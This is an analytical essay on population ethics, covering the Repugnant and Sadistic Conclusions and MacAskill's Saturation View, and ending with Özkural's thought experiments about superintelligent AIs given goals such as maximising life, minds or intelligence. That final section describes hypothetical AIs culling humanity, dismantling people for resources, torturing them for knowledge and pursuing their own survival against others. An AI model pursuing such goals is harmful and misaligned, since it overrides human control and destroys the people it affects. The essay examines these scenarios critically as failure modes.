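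The formula makes the value of a new life depend on everyone else who ever lives, however remote. In A, one more person raises the score only if that person's welfare is above 40, so having a child at 50 makes the world better. Now suppose astronomers discover the ruins of a distant civilization whose 100 billion people, all long dead, had lived at 80. The threshold rises to about 73, and having the same child makes the world worse, although nothing has changed about the child or anyone the child will ever meet. If the dead had lived at 20 instead, the threshold would be about 23, and even having a child at 30 would make the world better.

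The total view does not have this problem because it adds up lives separately, so anyone unaffected by a choice drops out of the comparison. But *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* observes that additive theories almost always treat the difference made by adding more and more people as astronomically large, while theories like the average view need not.

Raising the constant from 10^10 to 10^14 would make the distant dead matter less, and the child at 50 would then improve the world in each of these cases. But A would score about 8 × 10^11 and Z about 9 × 10^11, so the enormous drab population would now rank higher. The problem with the child would return only in a still larger world of happy people.

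The original formula also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. If someone must add to A either 10 trillion lives at 0.1 or a billion at minus 100, the score falls to about 2 billion in the first case and 333 billion in the second, so the formula ranks adding the billion lives of torment as the better choice. Bossert and colleagues prove that the problem extends to a broad class of views, including variable-value and critical-level views. Given a mild condition about very large populations, any view in this class that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic one.

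Additional suffering also counts for less as more people suffer. A world where everyone lives at minus 100 can never score below minus 10^12, so once the population is vast, another billion tormented people hardly change the score. Parfit objected that the badness of further suffering never declines. A theorist could apply the discount only to good lives, but this creates another problem. If a world has a billion happy people and one miserable one, and both numbers repeatedly increase tenfold, the value of the happiness approaches a limit but the badness of the misery does not, so a world that began as good eventually counts as bad. The Saturation View, discussed below, is an attempt to avoid these problems by appealing to variety instead.

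### Impossibility theorems and the 2021 statement

Arrhenius identified several conditions that seem very hard to give up and proved that no ranking of populations, whatever formula it uses, can satisfy them all. The conditions include avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion, and not ranking an unequal population above an equal one of the same size with higher average welfare.

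The theorems leave open which condition to drop. The total view violates only the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion, so some philosophers take the theorems as reasons to accept that conclusion. The philosopher Simon Knutsson instead rejects as immoral the assumption, used in most of the theorems, that making happy people happier can compensate for another person's misery. His objection doesn't apply to the argument from A to Z, since nobody in those worlds is miserable.

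By 2021 a number of specialists thought the field was paying too much attention to the Repugnant Conclusion. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) issued a joint statement with 29 signatories, including Broome and Ng. They agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that the theory's other properties matter and may prove decisive. They also agreed that we have no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense just because the conclusion follows from plausible principles. They did not endorse the Repugnant Conclusion or the total view.

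The signatories had different reasons. Some doubt that the idea of a life worth living is clear enough to build the argument on. Others think that a theory could imply the conclusion without recommending anything repugnant in practice, because nobody will face that choice. Several distrust the intuition against Z, partly because people cannot grasp very large numbers.

The point about large numbers seems weak. Parfit answered that people who reject Z believe that no number of drab lives would be enough, and we can understand that belief without being able to picture 10 trillion of anything. Huemer's suspicion of self-interest is harder to dismiss. When people compare A with Z, they may imagine living in each and prefer A, overlooking the trillions of people who would exist only in Z. Near the end of his life, Parfit wrote that it had been a "mistake" to reject strong arguments merely because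 their conclusions seemed implausible.

### What remains of the case for more minds

None of this gives much support to the claim that adding intelligent beings always makes the world better. The total view comes closest, but on that view only welfare counts, and the resources used by brilliant minds that feel nothing might do more good supporting less intelligent animals that can feel, such as lizards. The number of intelligent minds would matter apart from how their lives go only if intelligence were good in itself, a question discussed below. Even then, each additional mind might add less value than the one before.

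More minds can still be better in many cases. On most views that allow new lives to have value, another billion flourishing minds, human or otherwise, would improve a thinly populated universe if they made nobody worse off. In the argument from A to Z, adding people does no harm, and in Huemer's version the original people gain from it. They lose at the next step, when their welfare drops from 81 to 0.1 so that trillions of others can gain 0.09 each. Someone could welcome any number of new minds alongside humanity and still deny that humans should give up nearly everything for them.

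## A universe of copies of the best life: the Saturation View

Most of the theories described so far compare worlds by how many lives they contain and how well those lives go, and ignore what the lives are like. Suppose a civilisation had fixed resources and could copy minds perfectly. On nearly all of these theories, it could do no better than to fill the universe with copies of whichever kind of life makes the best use of those resources. William MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem in *The Saturation View*, a draft that grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney and was published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2026. *The Saturation View* proposes a theory on which such a universe would be much worse than a varied one.

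### Variety and Homogeneity

MacAskill compares two worlds of the same vast size. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, hardly any two people are alike, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. He thinks Variety is better, but two principles that nearly all theories accept imply the opposite:

- **Pareto:** If the same individuals exist in two worlds, and in one of them someone is better off and nobody is worse off, that world is better.
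- **Anonymity:** If two worlds have the same number of individuals at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

In a small example, Variety contains three people with welfare of 90, 95 and 100. MacAskill's Variety* is the same world except that the first two people also have welfare of 100, so Pareto implies that it is better than Variety. Homogeneity contains three copies of the third person, all with welfare of 100, so Anonymity implies that it is as good as Variety*. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety. The argument works for any numbers, so no theory that includes both principles can rank Variety higher.

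Livermore had already noticed that valuing variety conflicts with Pareto. He adds a second principle, Indifference, under which two worlds are equally good if everyone has the same welfare in both. Anyone who gives variety any weight must reject Indifference. Someone who uses variety only to break ties can keep Pareto, but must rank Homogeneity above Variety, because Homogeneity has more total welfare.

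MacAskill and Livermore both let variety outweigh some welfare, and adopt weaker principles that apply only when variety stays the same. On MacAskill's versions, Variety* is still better than Variety, since each person keeps the same type of life. But the principles no longer imply that Homogeneity is as good as Variety*, because the lives in Homogeneity are all of one type.

Some readers doubted that Homogeneity makes sense as described. One commenter on Forethought's newsletter pointed out that an exact copy of someone from Variety would remember friends who had never existed. If real relationships are part of a good life, the copies are much worse off than the original. One could copy whole communities instead, and the proof still works if everyone in the copied community is at least as well off as their counterparts elsewhere. But a universe of copies of an improved Earth seems much less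 bleak than a universe of copies of one person.

### MacAskill's arguments for variety

MacAskill grants that variety is often useful, and that people who are unsure what is valuable should hedge. But he doesn't think these points fully explain the preference for Variety, and he gives four arguments that variety is good in itself.

MacAskill imagines a moment of falling in love, or a flash of insight, that is better than anything anyone has ever felt. Another moment is very slightly better and uses the same resources, so the world repeats that one almost endlessly and the first never happens. He feels this as a tremendous loss. JKM, a commenter on MacAskill's forum post of *The Saturation View* (2026), tried the same case with two kinds of torture, saw no appeal in variety and wanted only less suffering. Baum and Owe's preference for three people to suffer the same kind of pain suggests that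 variety may matter differently for good experiences and for suffering.

The second argument starts with a single life. Someone who could live for an enormously long time would probably choose a wide range of wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to be bored. Philosophers including C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare have suggested judging an outcome by imagining that you will live through every life in it. By that test, variety makes an outcome better if you would want it across those lives. Paolo Lammens objected in the same thread that people can't really imagine repetition without boredom, so their ordinary dislike of it affects the answer. Another difficulty is that a person can look back on a varied life as a whole, but nobody looks back on everyone's lives. This may not matter, since remembering variety might add nothing to a life.

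MacAskill's third argument is that the first instance of something often has special value. Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than any replica, and reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. He suggests that lives and experiences may be similar. The comparison is loose because the original statue and the first expedition took more skill or courage than the repeats, whereas falling in love was no harder for the first person who did it than for people since.

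His last argument is that valuing variety helps with several other problems in population ethics. As JKM noted, this supports the Saturation View as a whole more than it supports the intuition about variety. It is also the argument that depends most on the details of the theory.

### From types to illumination

The theory starts by sorting experiences into types according to what they are like, for example whether they are joyful or awed, visual or auditory, simple or complex. Welfare is not part of the type, so a bicycle ride can become more pleasant and still be the same type of experience. The types form a landscape in which the distance between two types measures how different they are.

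A good experience adds intensity to its own point in the landscape in proportion to its welfare. It adds less to nearby points and nothing to points beyond a certain distance, called its reach. The intensity at a point is the sum of what all experiences contribute there.

A saturation function, written φ, then converts intensity into illumination. It starts at zero and always rises, but more and more slowly, and never reaches 1. MacAskill compares the landscape to a dark colour wheel under an array of tiny lamps. Each experience sends current to the lamps around its own colour. The first few experiences in one part of the wheel brighten it noticeably, and later ones there add less and less light.

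Bad experiences go through the same steps separately. In symbols, the value of a world is

value = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds

Here I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the intensities of good and bad experience at type s, and C(s) is the most value that type can contribute. The integrals add up the results over the landscape. The total of C is finite, so there is a limit to how good or bad any world can be.

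Copies still have value on the Saturation View. In a reply to critics, *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* (2026), MacAskill contrasts it with the idea that two exactly identical experiences are one experience. On that idea, an exact copy of a blissful experience adds nothing, but a copy in which one background object has a slightly different shade adds the full amount. On the Saturation View, either copy adds almost as much as the first experience did. Another experience adds little only when there are already very many similar ones, identical or not.

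### A landscape of nine cells

The Forethought draft illustrates this with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells are types of experience with welfare of at least 0.01, or at most minus 0.01 if they are bad. The centre cell is a single type for all experiences with welfare closer to zero. An experience in an outer cell spreads its welfare equally over that cell and all its neighbours, including diagonal ones, so the welfare is shared among four cells if the experience is in a corner and six if it is on an edge. An experience in the centre adds welfare only to the centre. The saturation function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1).

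Suppose a corner cell has 8 units of good experience and an edge cell beside it has 6. The corner cell sends 2 units to each of four cells, itself included, and the edge cell sends 1 unit to each of six, which include the same four. Four cells therefore have an intensity of 3 and an illumination of 0.75, and two have an intensity of 1 and an illumination of 0.5, for a total illumination of 4. If another corner cell has 4 units of suffering, four cells have a negative intensity of 1, which subtracts 2 and leaves the world with a value of 2.

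Now take 800 units of good experience and distribute them in two ways:

| Intensity | All 800 in one edge cell | 100 in each outer cell |
|---|---|---|
| Four corners | 133.3 in two, 0 in two | 58.3 each |
| Four edge cells | 133.3 in three, 0 in one | 100 each |
| Centre | 133.3 | 166.7 |
| **Value of the world** | **about 5.96** | **about 8.89** |

The figures 5.96 and 8.89 are this reference's own calculations. The draft gives only the limits, 6 for a world with one type of experience and 9 for the whole grid. Adding welfare to the single edge cell can never raise the first world's value to 6, so it always stays below the second world's.

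With 0.8 units instead of 800, the same two arrangements score about 0.71 and 0.73. Variety hardly matters at that scale, and the view works much like the total view. MacAskill wants this to hold for all ordinary populations. He proposes that φ should stay almost straight until the number of similar experiences is very large, and that each experience should light only a tiny part of the landscape. The landscape would then need at least trillions of trillions of cells.

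### Low-welfare confinement

MacAskill uses the same grid to show how his view blocks Parfit's argument from A to Z. His version of A has 10^49 people with a welfare of 10 in each outer cell, and its score is very close to 9. Making all of these people slightly happier and adding 10^100 people with a welfare of 0.001 in the centre raises the score slightly.

The last step would bring everyone down to the same very low level of welfare. MacAskill accepts such a step as an improvement only if people keep the same types of experience. They can't do that here, because the types in the outer cells don't exist at such low welfare. Everyone would have to move to the centre cell, and a world with only the centre cell scores less than 1.

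This works because MacAskill assumes what he calls low-welfare confinement, which means that barely good experiences, in any number and any arrangement, cannot produce as much value as better ones can. Without this assumption, variety would not block the conclusion, because if barely good experiences came in all nine types and lit as many cells as the others, a sufficiently huge number of them would outscore any given happy world. The upper limit on φ is necessary too. One reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why illumination should not grow like a logarithm, which also rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit. If it did, enough people in the centre cell could outweigh everyone else.

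MacAskill defends confinement in two ways. First, he says that the landscape represents which variety is worth having and need not describe any independent facts about similarity. Since the Repugnant Conclusion seems repugnant, he argues, we can conclude that the variety in a drab world is not worth much. Second, he argues that some types of experience, such as creative insight, can't be only just worth having. Others, such as a bicycle ride, can, but few types seem to exist only at very low welfare.

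Lammens called the assumption an ad hoc patch, since barely good lives might be just as varied as excellent ones. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* extends the complaint to the whole landscape, which MacAskill and his collaborators calibrate to their own intuitions. In his first defence, MacAskill mostly concedes the point. Philosophers often revise a theory until it fits firm judgements, and this is reasonable. But if the aversion to Z determines the shape of the landscape, the landscape can't also explain why Z is worse, and someone who doubts that Z is worse has no reason to accept the landscape.

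The second defence is stronger, but only if we count experiences rather than lives. A life can contain great joy and nearly as much agony, and still be barely worth living overall. A vast population of these rollercoaster lives could have every type of wonderful experience. MacAskill leans towards counting experiences, so he accepts that such a world could be better than a smaller happy one, and he doesn't find this repugnant.

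Livermore thinks lives are the more natural unit, because it is hard to say where one experience ends and another begins. The choice of unit also affects the monoculture problem. In one of his examples, three people each have experiences X, Y and Z, in that order, so they live identical lives. In another, the same nine experiences are divided differently, so that one person has Y twice and another has Z twice. The two worlds are equally varied if we count experiences, but only the second has any variety if we count lives. Under a theory that counts experiences, there would therefore be little wrong with a universe of copies of one person, if that person's life was varied enough.

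Livermore draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Repugnant Conclusion. He suspects that people are repelled partly by the sameness of the lives they imagine, and notes that one philosopher described the drab world as "swarming" with people. If the lives in a large population were barely worth living but as varied as those in a small happy world, he doesn't think it would be obviously repugnant to prefer the larger population.

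Confinement also keeps only some happy worlds from being beaten by a drab one. MacAskill needs at least one such world, and the one in his example has nearly 10^50 people, while Parfit's A has 10 billion. If we count lives, and each can light at most one part in 10^24 of the landscape, then everyone in A together lights at most one part in 10^14. If barely good lives can light more than that, some enormous and varied population of them is better than A, though an enormous population that only listens to muzak might not be.

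### Gambles on a better universe

The ceiling on value also prevents what philosophers call fanaticism. A theory is fanatical if it implies that, however good a guaranteed outcome is, it would be better to take some gamble that has a tiny chance of something even better and otherwise yields nothing. The total view is fanatical when combined with the usual rule of maximising expected value, because it sets no limit on how good an outcome can be.

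On the Saturation View, no outcome can be worth more than a maximum, V_max, so a guaranteed outcome with value V(B) is better than any gamble whose chance of success is less than V(B)/V_max. In the nine-cell model, a guaranteed world with a score of 8 is better than any gamble whose chance of success is below eight in nine.

The best-known argument leading to fanaticism uses a series of gambles that each look attractive. Someone guaranteed a good outcome is offered ten times as much welfare in exchange for a one-in-a-thousand risk of ending up with nothing. Refusing seems foolish, and it seems just as foolish when the same offer is repeated. After 50,000 such trades, the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 5 × 10^21.

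MacAskill says the trades should stop when more welfare could only come from experiences very similar to those that already exist in abundance. Under the toy formula, starting from the varied world above, which scores 8.89, the first two trades are worth making and the third isn't. After two trades, the score is within about 0.001 of the maximum, so a one-in-a-thousand risk outweighs any further gain. A purely mathematical limit on value would stop the trades too, but the Saturation View at least gives a reason why more welfare eventually stops mattering much.

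### What distant lives have to do with it

A theory is separable if people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. The Saturation View is not separable, and no theory that values variety can be, because whether a life adds variety depends on which other lives exist. MacAskill cites a proof that, given some standard assumptions, the only separable theories are critical-level views, including the total view.

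He argues that his theory breaks separability less badly than its rivals. If two populations light no points in common, the value of both together is the sum of their values. On the variable-value formula above, a happy civilisation that died out long ago could make it bad to have a child whose life would be well worth living. On the Saturation View, that civilisation would matter only if its members had experiences like the child's. The child's good experiences would then add less value, though they would never lower the total, because φ always rises. But if the theory counts experiences rather than lives, and the dead shared the child's joys but not the child's pains, those pains could outweigh the joys, and a life well worth living would lower the total.

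Philosophers often object to non-separable theories by asking why anyone should have to study ancient Egypt before deciding whether to have children. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) raised a version of this objection to a theory that adds up the average welfare of each generation, because it lets the value of a new life depend on intuitively irrelevant lives. MacAskill replies, in effect, that similar lives are relevant. He thinks that if perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it would be natural to prefer creating something new.

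Tobias Häberli objected on MacAskill's forum thread that, on the Saturation View, another deep and happy life adds almost nothing if enough similar people exist somewhere. The value of what we do would then depend on whether distant aliens have had such lives, which we may never learn. MacAskill says that these problems arise only with extraordinary numbers, but the Repugnant Conclusion also requires such numbers, and he counts it against the total view.

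The problem is worse if the universe is infinite. Every type of experience might then already exist infinitely many times, so another instance would add no value. One critic concluded that murder would make no difference to how good the world is. The draft acknowledges that we may well live in such a universe. MacAskill's preferred answer uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that another good experience still counts as an infinitely small improvement. The view could then rank our options, but every ordinary choice would depend on infinitely small differences.

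### Cheap suffering

Suffering saturates as well. Suppose one edge cell in the toy model already contains 800 units of suffering. Another 8 units lower the score by only about 0.0004. If nobody in this world has a good experience, adding one with a welfare of 0.005 raises the score by about 0.005, more than ten times as much. The view therefore implies that adding both the 8 units of suffering and the barely pleasant experience is better than adding neither. MacAskill calls this the problem of cheap suffering. As Häberli put it, torture is just as bad for its victim even if others have suffered the same thing. MacAskill considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view.

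The obvious solution is to let variety matter only among good things. Livermore favours this and would treat suffering as equally bad whether it is common or rare. But the theory becomes fanatical again if the badness of suffering has no limit and the goodness of happiness does. MacAskill describes a choice between a billion galaxies of suffering and a billion billion galaxies of bliss, where the bliss carries a tiny chance that some number of lives with welfare just below zero will also exist. If that number is large enough, the theory ranks the galaxies of suffering higher.

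He adds that any theory with a lower limit on value, once combined with expected value, will in some cases accept vast suffering for a small gain. Suppose you think it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or that it already contains immense suffering. You can do nothing, or you can act in a way that adds one barely good life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. If the existing suffering is great enough, acting has the higher expected value under the theory.

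This shows that the problem is hard to avoid, but that is not quite a defence of the Saturation View. MacAskill can make it very rare for extra suffering to count for little by setting the lower limit astronomically far down and keeping φ nearly straight until that point. He could also treat all suffering as one type, as he suggests in reply to readers who deny that a variety of tortures is worse than the same torture repeated. That would answer their objection, but suffering of a single type would still saturate.

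### Better for whom?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks Homogeneity is obviously better. Commenting on Forethought's newsletter, he wrote that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some particular person's life worse and nobody's better. That person could complain, and we could only reply by pointing to a variety that benefits no one. This may not describe the original case, because the copies in Homogeneity may be different people from the inhabitants of Variety. But we can easily imagine cases where the same people exist either way.

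*The Reified Referent* describes two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first has a foot massage and the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal. The massage and the meal are equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer one world to the other, but the Saturation View ranks the world with the massage higher. According to the essay, this makes sense only if we imagine a spectator who can see into both rooms and would be bored by two meals.

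MacAskill accepts that variety can make a world better without benefiting anyone. His claim is about the pattern of value in the world, and ruling out all such claims would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond what they do for people. He adds that someone who chooses a varied life over endless repetition of its best moment accepts some worse moments for the sake of the whole life. If the boundaries between people don't matter morally, as many utilitarians think, the same reasoning applies across lives.

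This second reply is hard to accept because the person who chooses a varied life lives all of it, whereas nobody lives the whole of Variety. One critic said that the Saturation View makes welfare good for the sake of the collection rather than for the individual who has it. But the total view has a similar difficulty, because nobody experiences the sum of everyone's welfare either. *The Reified Referent* answers that the total view only adds up what individuals feel, while the Saturation View discounts some of it for a reason that none of them feels. Its author admits to being unable to explain the difference fully. A commenter replied that adding up welfare is also a choice.

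Valuing diversity can affect how we treat people who already exist. Livermore imagines a medicine that could save either members of a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform group. Diversity favours saving the small group. He suggests that equal respect may outweigh diversity here, though perhaps not when the medicine treats infertility and the choice affects who will be born. MacAskill gives a similar worry as a main reason for counting experiences instead of lives. A theory that counted lives would favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones.

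Cosmos Institute objects on different grounds. Following Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill, it argues that people need varied surroundings to develop and that societies learn which lives are worth living by letting people try them. On this view, we need variety to find out what is good, and no theorist can work that out in advance. This is a strong reason not to impose a plan on the future, but it doesn't settle how to compare Variety with Homogeneity, because there we already know how well everyone's life goes and have nothing left to learn by experiment.

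### Where humans would stand

MacAskill concludes that a future full of joyful and very diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were human or derived from humans. Much of the range of valuable lives may be open only to artificial or alien minds, so the best future on this view would include them.

The rest is inference from the structure of the theory. Human experiences occupy some part of the landscape, and if no other minds have experiences like ours, a universe without humans leaves that part empty, however much bliss there is elsewhere in the landscape. This gives a reason for some human lives to exist even if other minds would gain more welfare from the same resources.

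The reason gets weaker as human lives accumulate. If past lives count, the experiences of everyone who has ever lived already provide some of the value available in the human region, so future humans might add less than the first ones did. On MacAskill's default settings the difference would be slight, because saturation requires an astronomical number of similar experiences, far more than human history contains. If φ levels off sooner, the difference could be large.

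How much value human experience adds also depends on how similar other minds are to ours. Suppose humans occupy one edge cell of the toy grid and other minds have 100 units of good experience in each of the other seven outer cells. Adding 100 units of human experience then raises the score by only about 0.02, because the neighbouring cells already light everything that humans would. In the full theory each experience lights a much smaller area, so only minds very like ours would have this effect. But a digital mind with exactly our kinds of experience would light the human region as well as we do, and the view gives no reason to prefer that humans, rather than digital minds, have those experiences.

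## An AI told to maximise life, minds or intelligence

The theories so far rank possible worlds but don't specify who would bring about the better ones. In *Godseed* (2014), the AI researcher Eray Özkural imagined giving that job to an AI that is far more capable than any human and has a goal that favours no particular species.

Özkural distrusted the more common proposal to build such an AI around human desires. He thought that always preferring humans to machines might be a sort of speciesism, and he worried that if human society degenerated, an AI devoted to human happiness would spend everything on petty pursuits. So he looked for goals that any civilised being, even an extraterrestrial, could accept. He examined eleven and tried to rank them from most benevolent to most malevolent, but concluded that none was purely good or evil.

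He did not mean these goals as predictions, and he considered it extremely unlikely that a badly programmed AI would wipe out humanity. He ignored how an AI could become so powerful, assumed that it had the power and freedom to carry out its goal, and asked what it would do. Four of his goals are versions of the idea that more life, more minds or more intelligence makes a better world.

### Four goals that look benevolent

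Özkural's preferred goal is to preserve life and culture and spread them throughout the universe in as much variety as possible. It looks benevolent because life and the minds that come with it may be the most precious things there are. An AI with this goal would send genetic material to barren planets, carry humans to new worlds and experiment with kinds of life that have never evolved. But if humans threatened the Earth's biosphere, it might "decimate humans to heal the earth".

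The preference for variety would not protect people much. Killing nine out of ten humans leaves the number of species unchanged, and if it prevents a mass extinction, the world ends up with many more species than otherwise. Culture is a better reason to keep people alive, but how good a reason depends on how culture is measured. Özkural suggests measuring it by the interesting information a society produces. All of human culture counts if anything new is interesting, but if only useful science and technology count, the AI has no reason to care about songs or the people who write them.

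Immanuel Kant described a similar reversal in *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment* (1790). One can say that plants exist to feed herbivores, herbivores to feed carnivores, and all of them to serve humans, who alone can form an idea of what things are for. One can also follow the naturalist Linnaeus and say that herbivores exist to keep plants in check, carnivores to keep herbivores in check, and humans to keep a balance by hunting. Kant observed that a human would then have "only the rank of a means". A human population that wrecked the balance would be failing at its only purpose, and an AI that cared about the balance would have a reason to reduce that population.

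Another goal is to maximise the number of free minds. Özkural sees this as reflecting a basic principle of democracy, that everyone should be free to think and act as long as they don't threaten the freedom of others. He says an AI with this goal would protect all minds, however small or fragile. But if the goal specifies only the number of minds, the AI could fill the universe with identical small ones, much as the total view might favour a universe full of Parfit's basking lizards.

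A goal of maximising the number of free minds does not protect each of them. Suppose a human body needs about 100 watts to stay alive and the smallest mind that counts as free needs one watt. The power that supports one human could support a hundred of these minds, and an AI that maximised only the total would replace the human with them. To protect every mind, the AI would need a rule against killing any of them, even when killing one would allow it to create more.

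Özkural considers requiring variety among the minds, a minimum standard of conscious thought, or a willingness to follow democratic principles. But a huge variety of new cultures might use up resources quickly and end in a struggle that favours the most ruthless, so he suggests a constitution that would define what qualifies a mind for rights and autonomy. A standard strict enough to exclude trivial minds might also exclude some humans, such as infants, and a test of democratic commitment would exclude many adults.

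The third goal, maximising intelligence, appeals to people who admire science. Özkural treats intelligence as skill at prediction, and good prediction needs general theories that work for many tasks, so this AI would be a sort of ideal scientist. But it would have no regard for life. He expects it to consume all the matter and energy in the solar system, including humans, and then spread outwards "like a cancer", just to make slightly better predictions.

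An AI that maximised wisdom would try to collect as much true information as possible. It might build particle accelerators out of black holes or try to create small universes. Özkural imagines it torturing people to measure how much pain they can stand. Depending on the exact mathematical definition of its goal, it might also dismantle whole star systems and archive digital records of them.

Özkural's AI is at best very knowledgeable, and "wisdom" is a generous name for that. We normally expect a wise person to know what is worth doing, so a torturer doesn't become wise by keeping accurate records. Still, knowledge is one of the things people most often call good in itself, and Özkural's example shows how badly things can go when an AI values nothing else.

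### Obstacles, raw material and poor performers

People are expendable to these AIs for different reasons. To the AI that spreads life, people are obstacles only while they damage the biosphere. If they stopped, it would have no reason to kill them. Another of Özkural's designs, whose only goal is its own survival, is harder to satisfy because it treats every other intelligent being as a possible threat.

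The AI that maximises intelligence would treat people as raw material. It would take them apart for their matter and energy, as it would an asteroid, and nothing they did would change that. They would be safe for as long as it had easier sources, but an AI with no limit on its goal would eventually use those up. The people in the pain experiments are raw material too, although the AI has to keep them alive because it needs their reactions.

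People have some value to the AI that maximises free minds, but other things have more. The physicist Max Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this problem is very general. An AI needs a goal that stays well defined however much it learns about the world, and only goals about physical quantities are sure to do so. He lists several quantities it could maximise, including its ability to predict the future, the computing capacity of the universe, and the amount of consciousness, if consciousness corresponds to a measurable property of how information is integrated. Humans are a historical accident and not the best way to maximise any such quantity, so the AI could do better without us.

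One goal on Tegmark's list, to maximise the fraction of all matter that is in the form of a particular organism, seems to be an exception. His examples are humans and the bacterium *E. coli*. If the organism is human, humans are the best solution. But the goal doesn't specify how the humans live, so it could still be terrible for them. The AI might pack them together as tightly as it could while keeping them alive.

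The case of poor performers bears most directly on whether more minds make a better world. Those who are obstacles can change their behaviour, and those who are raw material can sometimes be left alone because there is plenty elsewhere. But poor performers lose out even if they harm nobody and the AI fully recognises what they are worth. An unconstrained follower of the total view would have to treat them the same way if other beings gained more welfare from the same resources. Whether such treatment could ever be justified is a further question, but it would be hard to justify if what is being maximised were not good.

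### Özkural's remedies

Özkural's simplest suggestion is to make the goals less selfish. He proposes an AI that builds a fair society of very intelligent minds, who would pursue wisdom together without destroying anything, rather than one that gathers wisdom for itself. An AI seeking its own survival could seek everyone's instead. This would help with the goals that are about the AI itself, but spreading life and multiplying free minds were already unselfish goals, and they still went wrong.

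He also recommends combining goals, so that the AI doesn't fixate on one of them. Curiosity, for example, needs a second goal of preserving as much life as possible. He thinks the goal about life and culture did best because it was already a mixture. It is also the goal that might lead the AI to cull humanity, because a mixture still needs a rate for trading one good against another. Suppose the AI maximises the number of surviving species plus 10,000 times the fraction of human culture that survives. A cull that destroyed a tenth of human culture would lower the score by 1,000 points, so the AI would carry it out if it saved more than 1,000 species.

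A third remedy is to limit the AI to a fixed amount of energy and a fixed region of space and time. Once it had used these up, it would stop and wait for instructions. Özkural calls such an AI semi-autonomous and would use it to run farms, power supplies and even cities. These limits would keep the AI that maximises intelligence from consuming the solar system, but without other safeguards, an AI with a small laboratory could still torture the people in it.

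Özkural therefore adds a rule of non-interference, which he describes as a generalisation of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He offers several versions:

- The AI may not physically interact with any other agent.
- It may not physically damage any agent.
- It may not do anything that shortens an agent's life.
- It may not interfere with the activities of any other intelligent agent.

These versions would have very different effects. An AI that could never touch anyone could not pull a child out of a river. A ban on physical damage would rule out surgery, unless it made an exception for damage that does more good than harm. A ban on shortening lives would permit torture that didn't shorten the victim's life. The last version, which he calls a prime directive, protects people's choices as well as their bodies, but it would also stop the AI from preventing a murder. To make it more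 precise, he proposes that the AI should try to keep its actions statistically independent of the events around another agent, so that what it does makes no difference to them.

Mixing goals changes how the AI ranks worlds, and a budget limits how far it can go in pursuit of the best one. Non-interference is a constraint on how it may treat other agents, like the rule against committing one murder to prevent two. It would protect humans whether they were obstacles, raw material or poor performers. But it would protect them as agents, and no more than any other agent, so they could still dwindle or starve without the AI interfering.

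Özkural knew that an AI with only this rule would not get along well with people, so he would add social instincts. One is based on attachment, which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought was important for developing higher intelligence. The AI would have a particular human as a role model, like being near that person and learn by imitation, so how well it turned out would presumably depend a great deal on that person.

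### Whether intelligence is good in itself

When discussing the AI that maximises intelligence, Özkural asks what all the thinking would be for, and whether an intelligence explosion, in which an AI keeps making itself more intelligent, could be an end in itself. "I think not," he writes, because it would be a terrible waste of resources.

This shows that intelligence is not the only good, since the AI destroys so much else, but not that intelligence is worthless apart from its uses. Friendship may be good in itself even though an AI that tore up inhabited planets to make more friends would do great harm. Kant makes a different point in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, that intelligence is desirable in many respects but can become extremely bad when a bad will directs it. A poisoner, for example, is more dangerous for being clever. Intelligence could still be good in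 itself when someone uses it well.

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of the intelligent life in *Utilitarianism*, where he wrote that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". Critics had complained that a philosophy based on pleasure was fit only for pigs. Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. He held that one pleasure is better than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer it, apart from any feeling that they ought to. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is so much better that quantity hardly matters.

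Mill thought that few people would agree to become an animal in return for all of an animal's pleasures, and that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if the fool were more satisfied. He put this down mainly to a sense of dignity. He also distinguished happiness from contentment. A creature that can enjoy very little is easy to satisfy, but it isn't happier than one that can enjoy much more and knows what it is missing.

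Mill admitted that many people who once loved higher things become lazy and selfish as they get older. He explained that the capacity for higher pleasures is easily lost, and that these people had lost it, so they were not really choosing between higher and lower pleasures. This may often be true, but it lets him dismiss almost any judge who disagrees with him. The comparison with animals is also harder than he suggests, because Socrates knows what it is like to enjoy a meal but not what it is like to be a creature that wants nothing else.

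The more troubling possibility for humans is that Mill's test works. Suppose an artificial mind could enjoy everything we enjoy, along with pleasures far beyond us that it would never give up for any amount of ours. By Mill's reasoning, we would be the fools, and if we disagreed, it would be because we knew only our own side of the question.

But Mill valued intelligence and the other higher faculties for the pleasures they make possible, not as goods in themselves. He held that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends. His preference for a dissatisfied Socrates over a satisfied pig therefore assumes that Socrates can feel. An AI that reasoned better than Socrates but felt nothing would have no pleasures to compare, so Mill's argument would give no reason to rank it above a pig.

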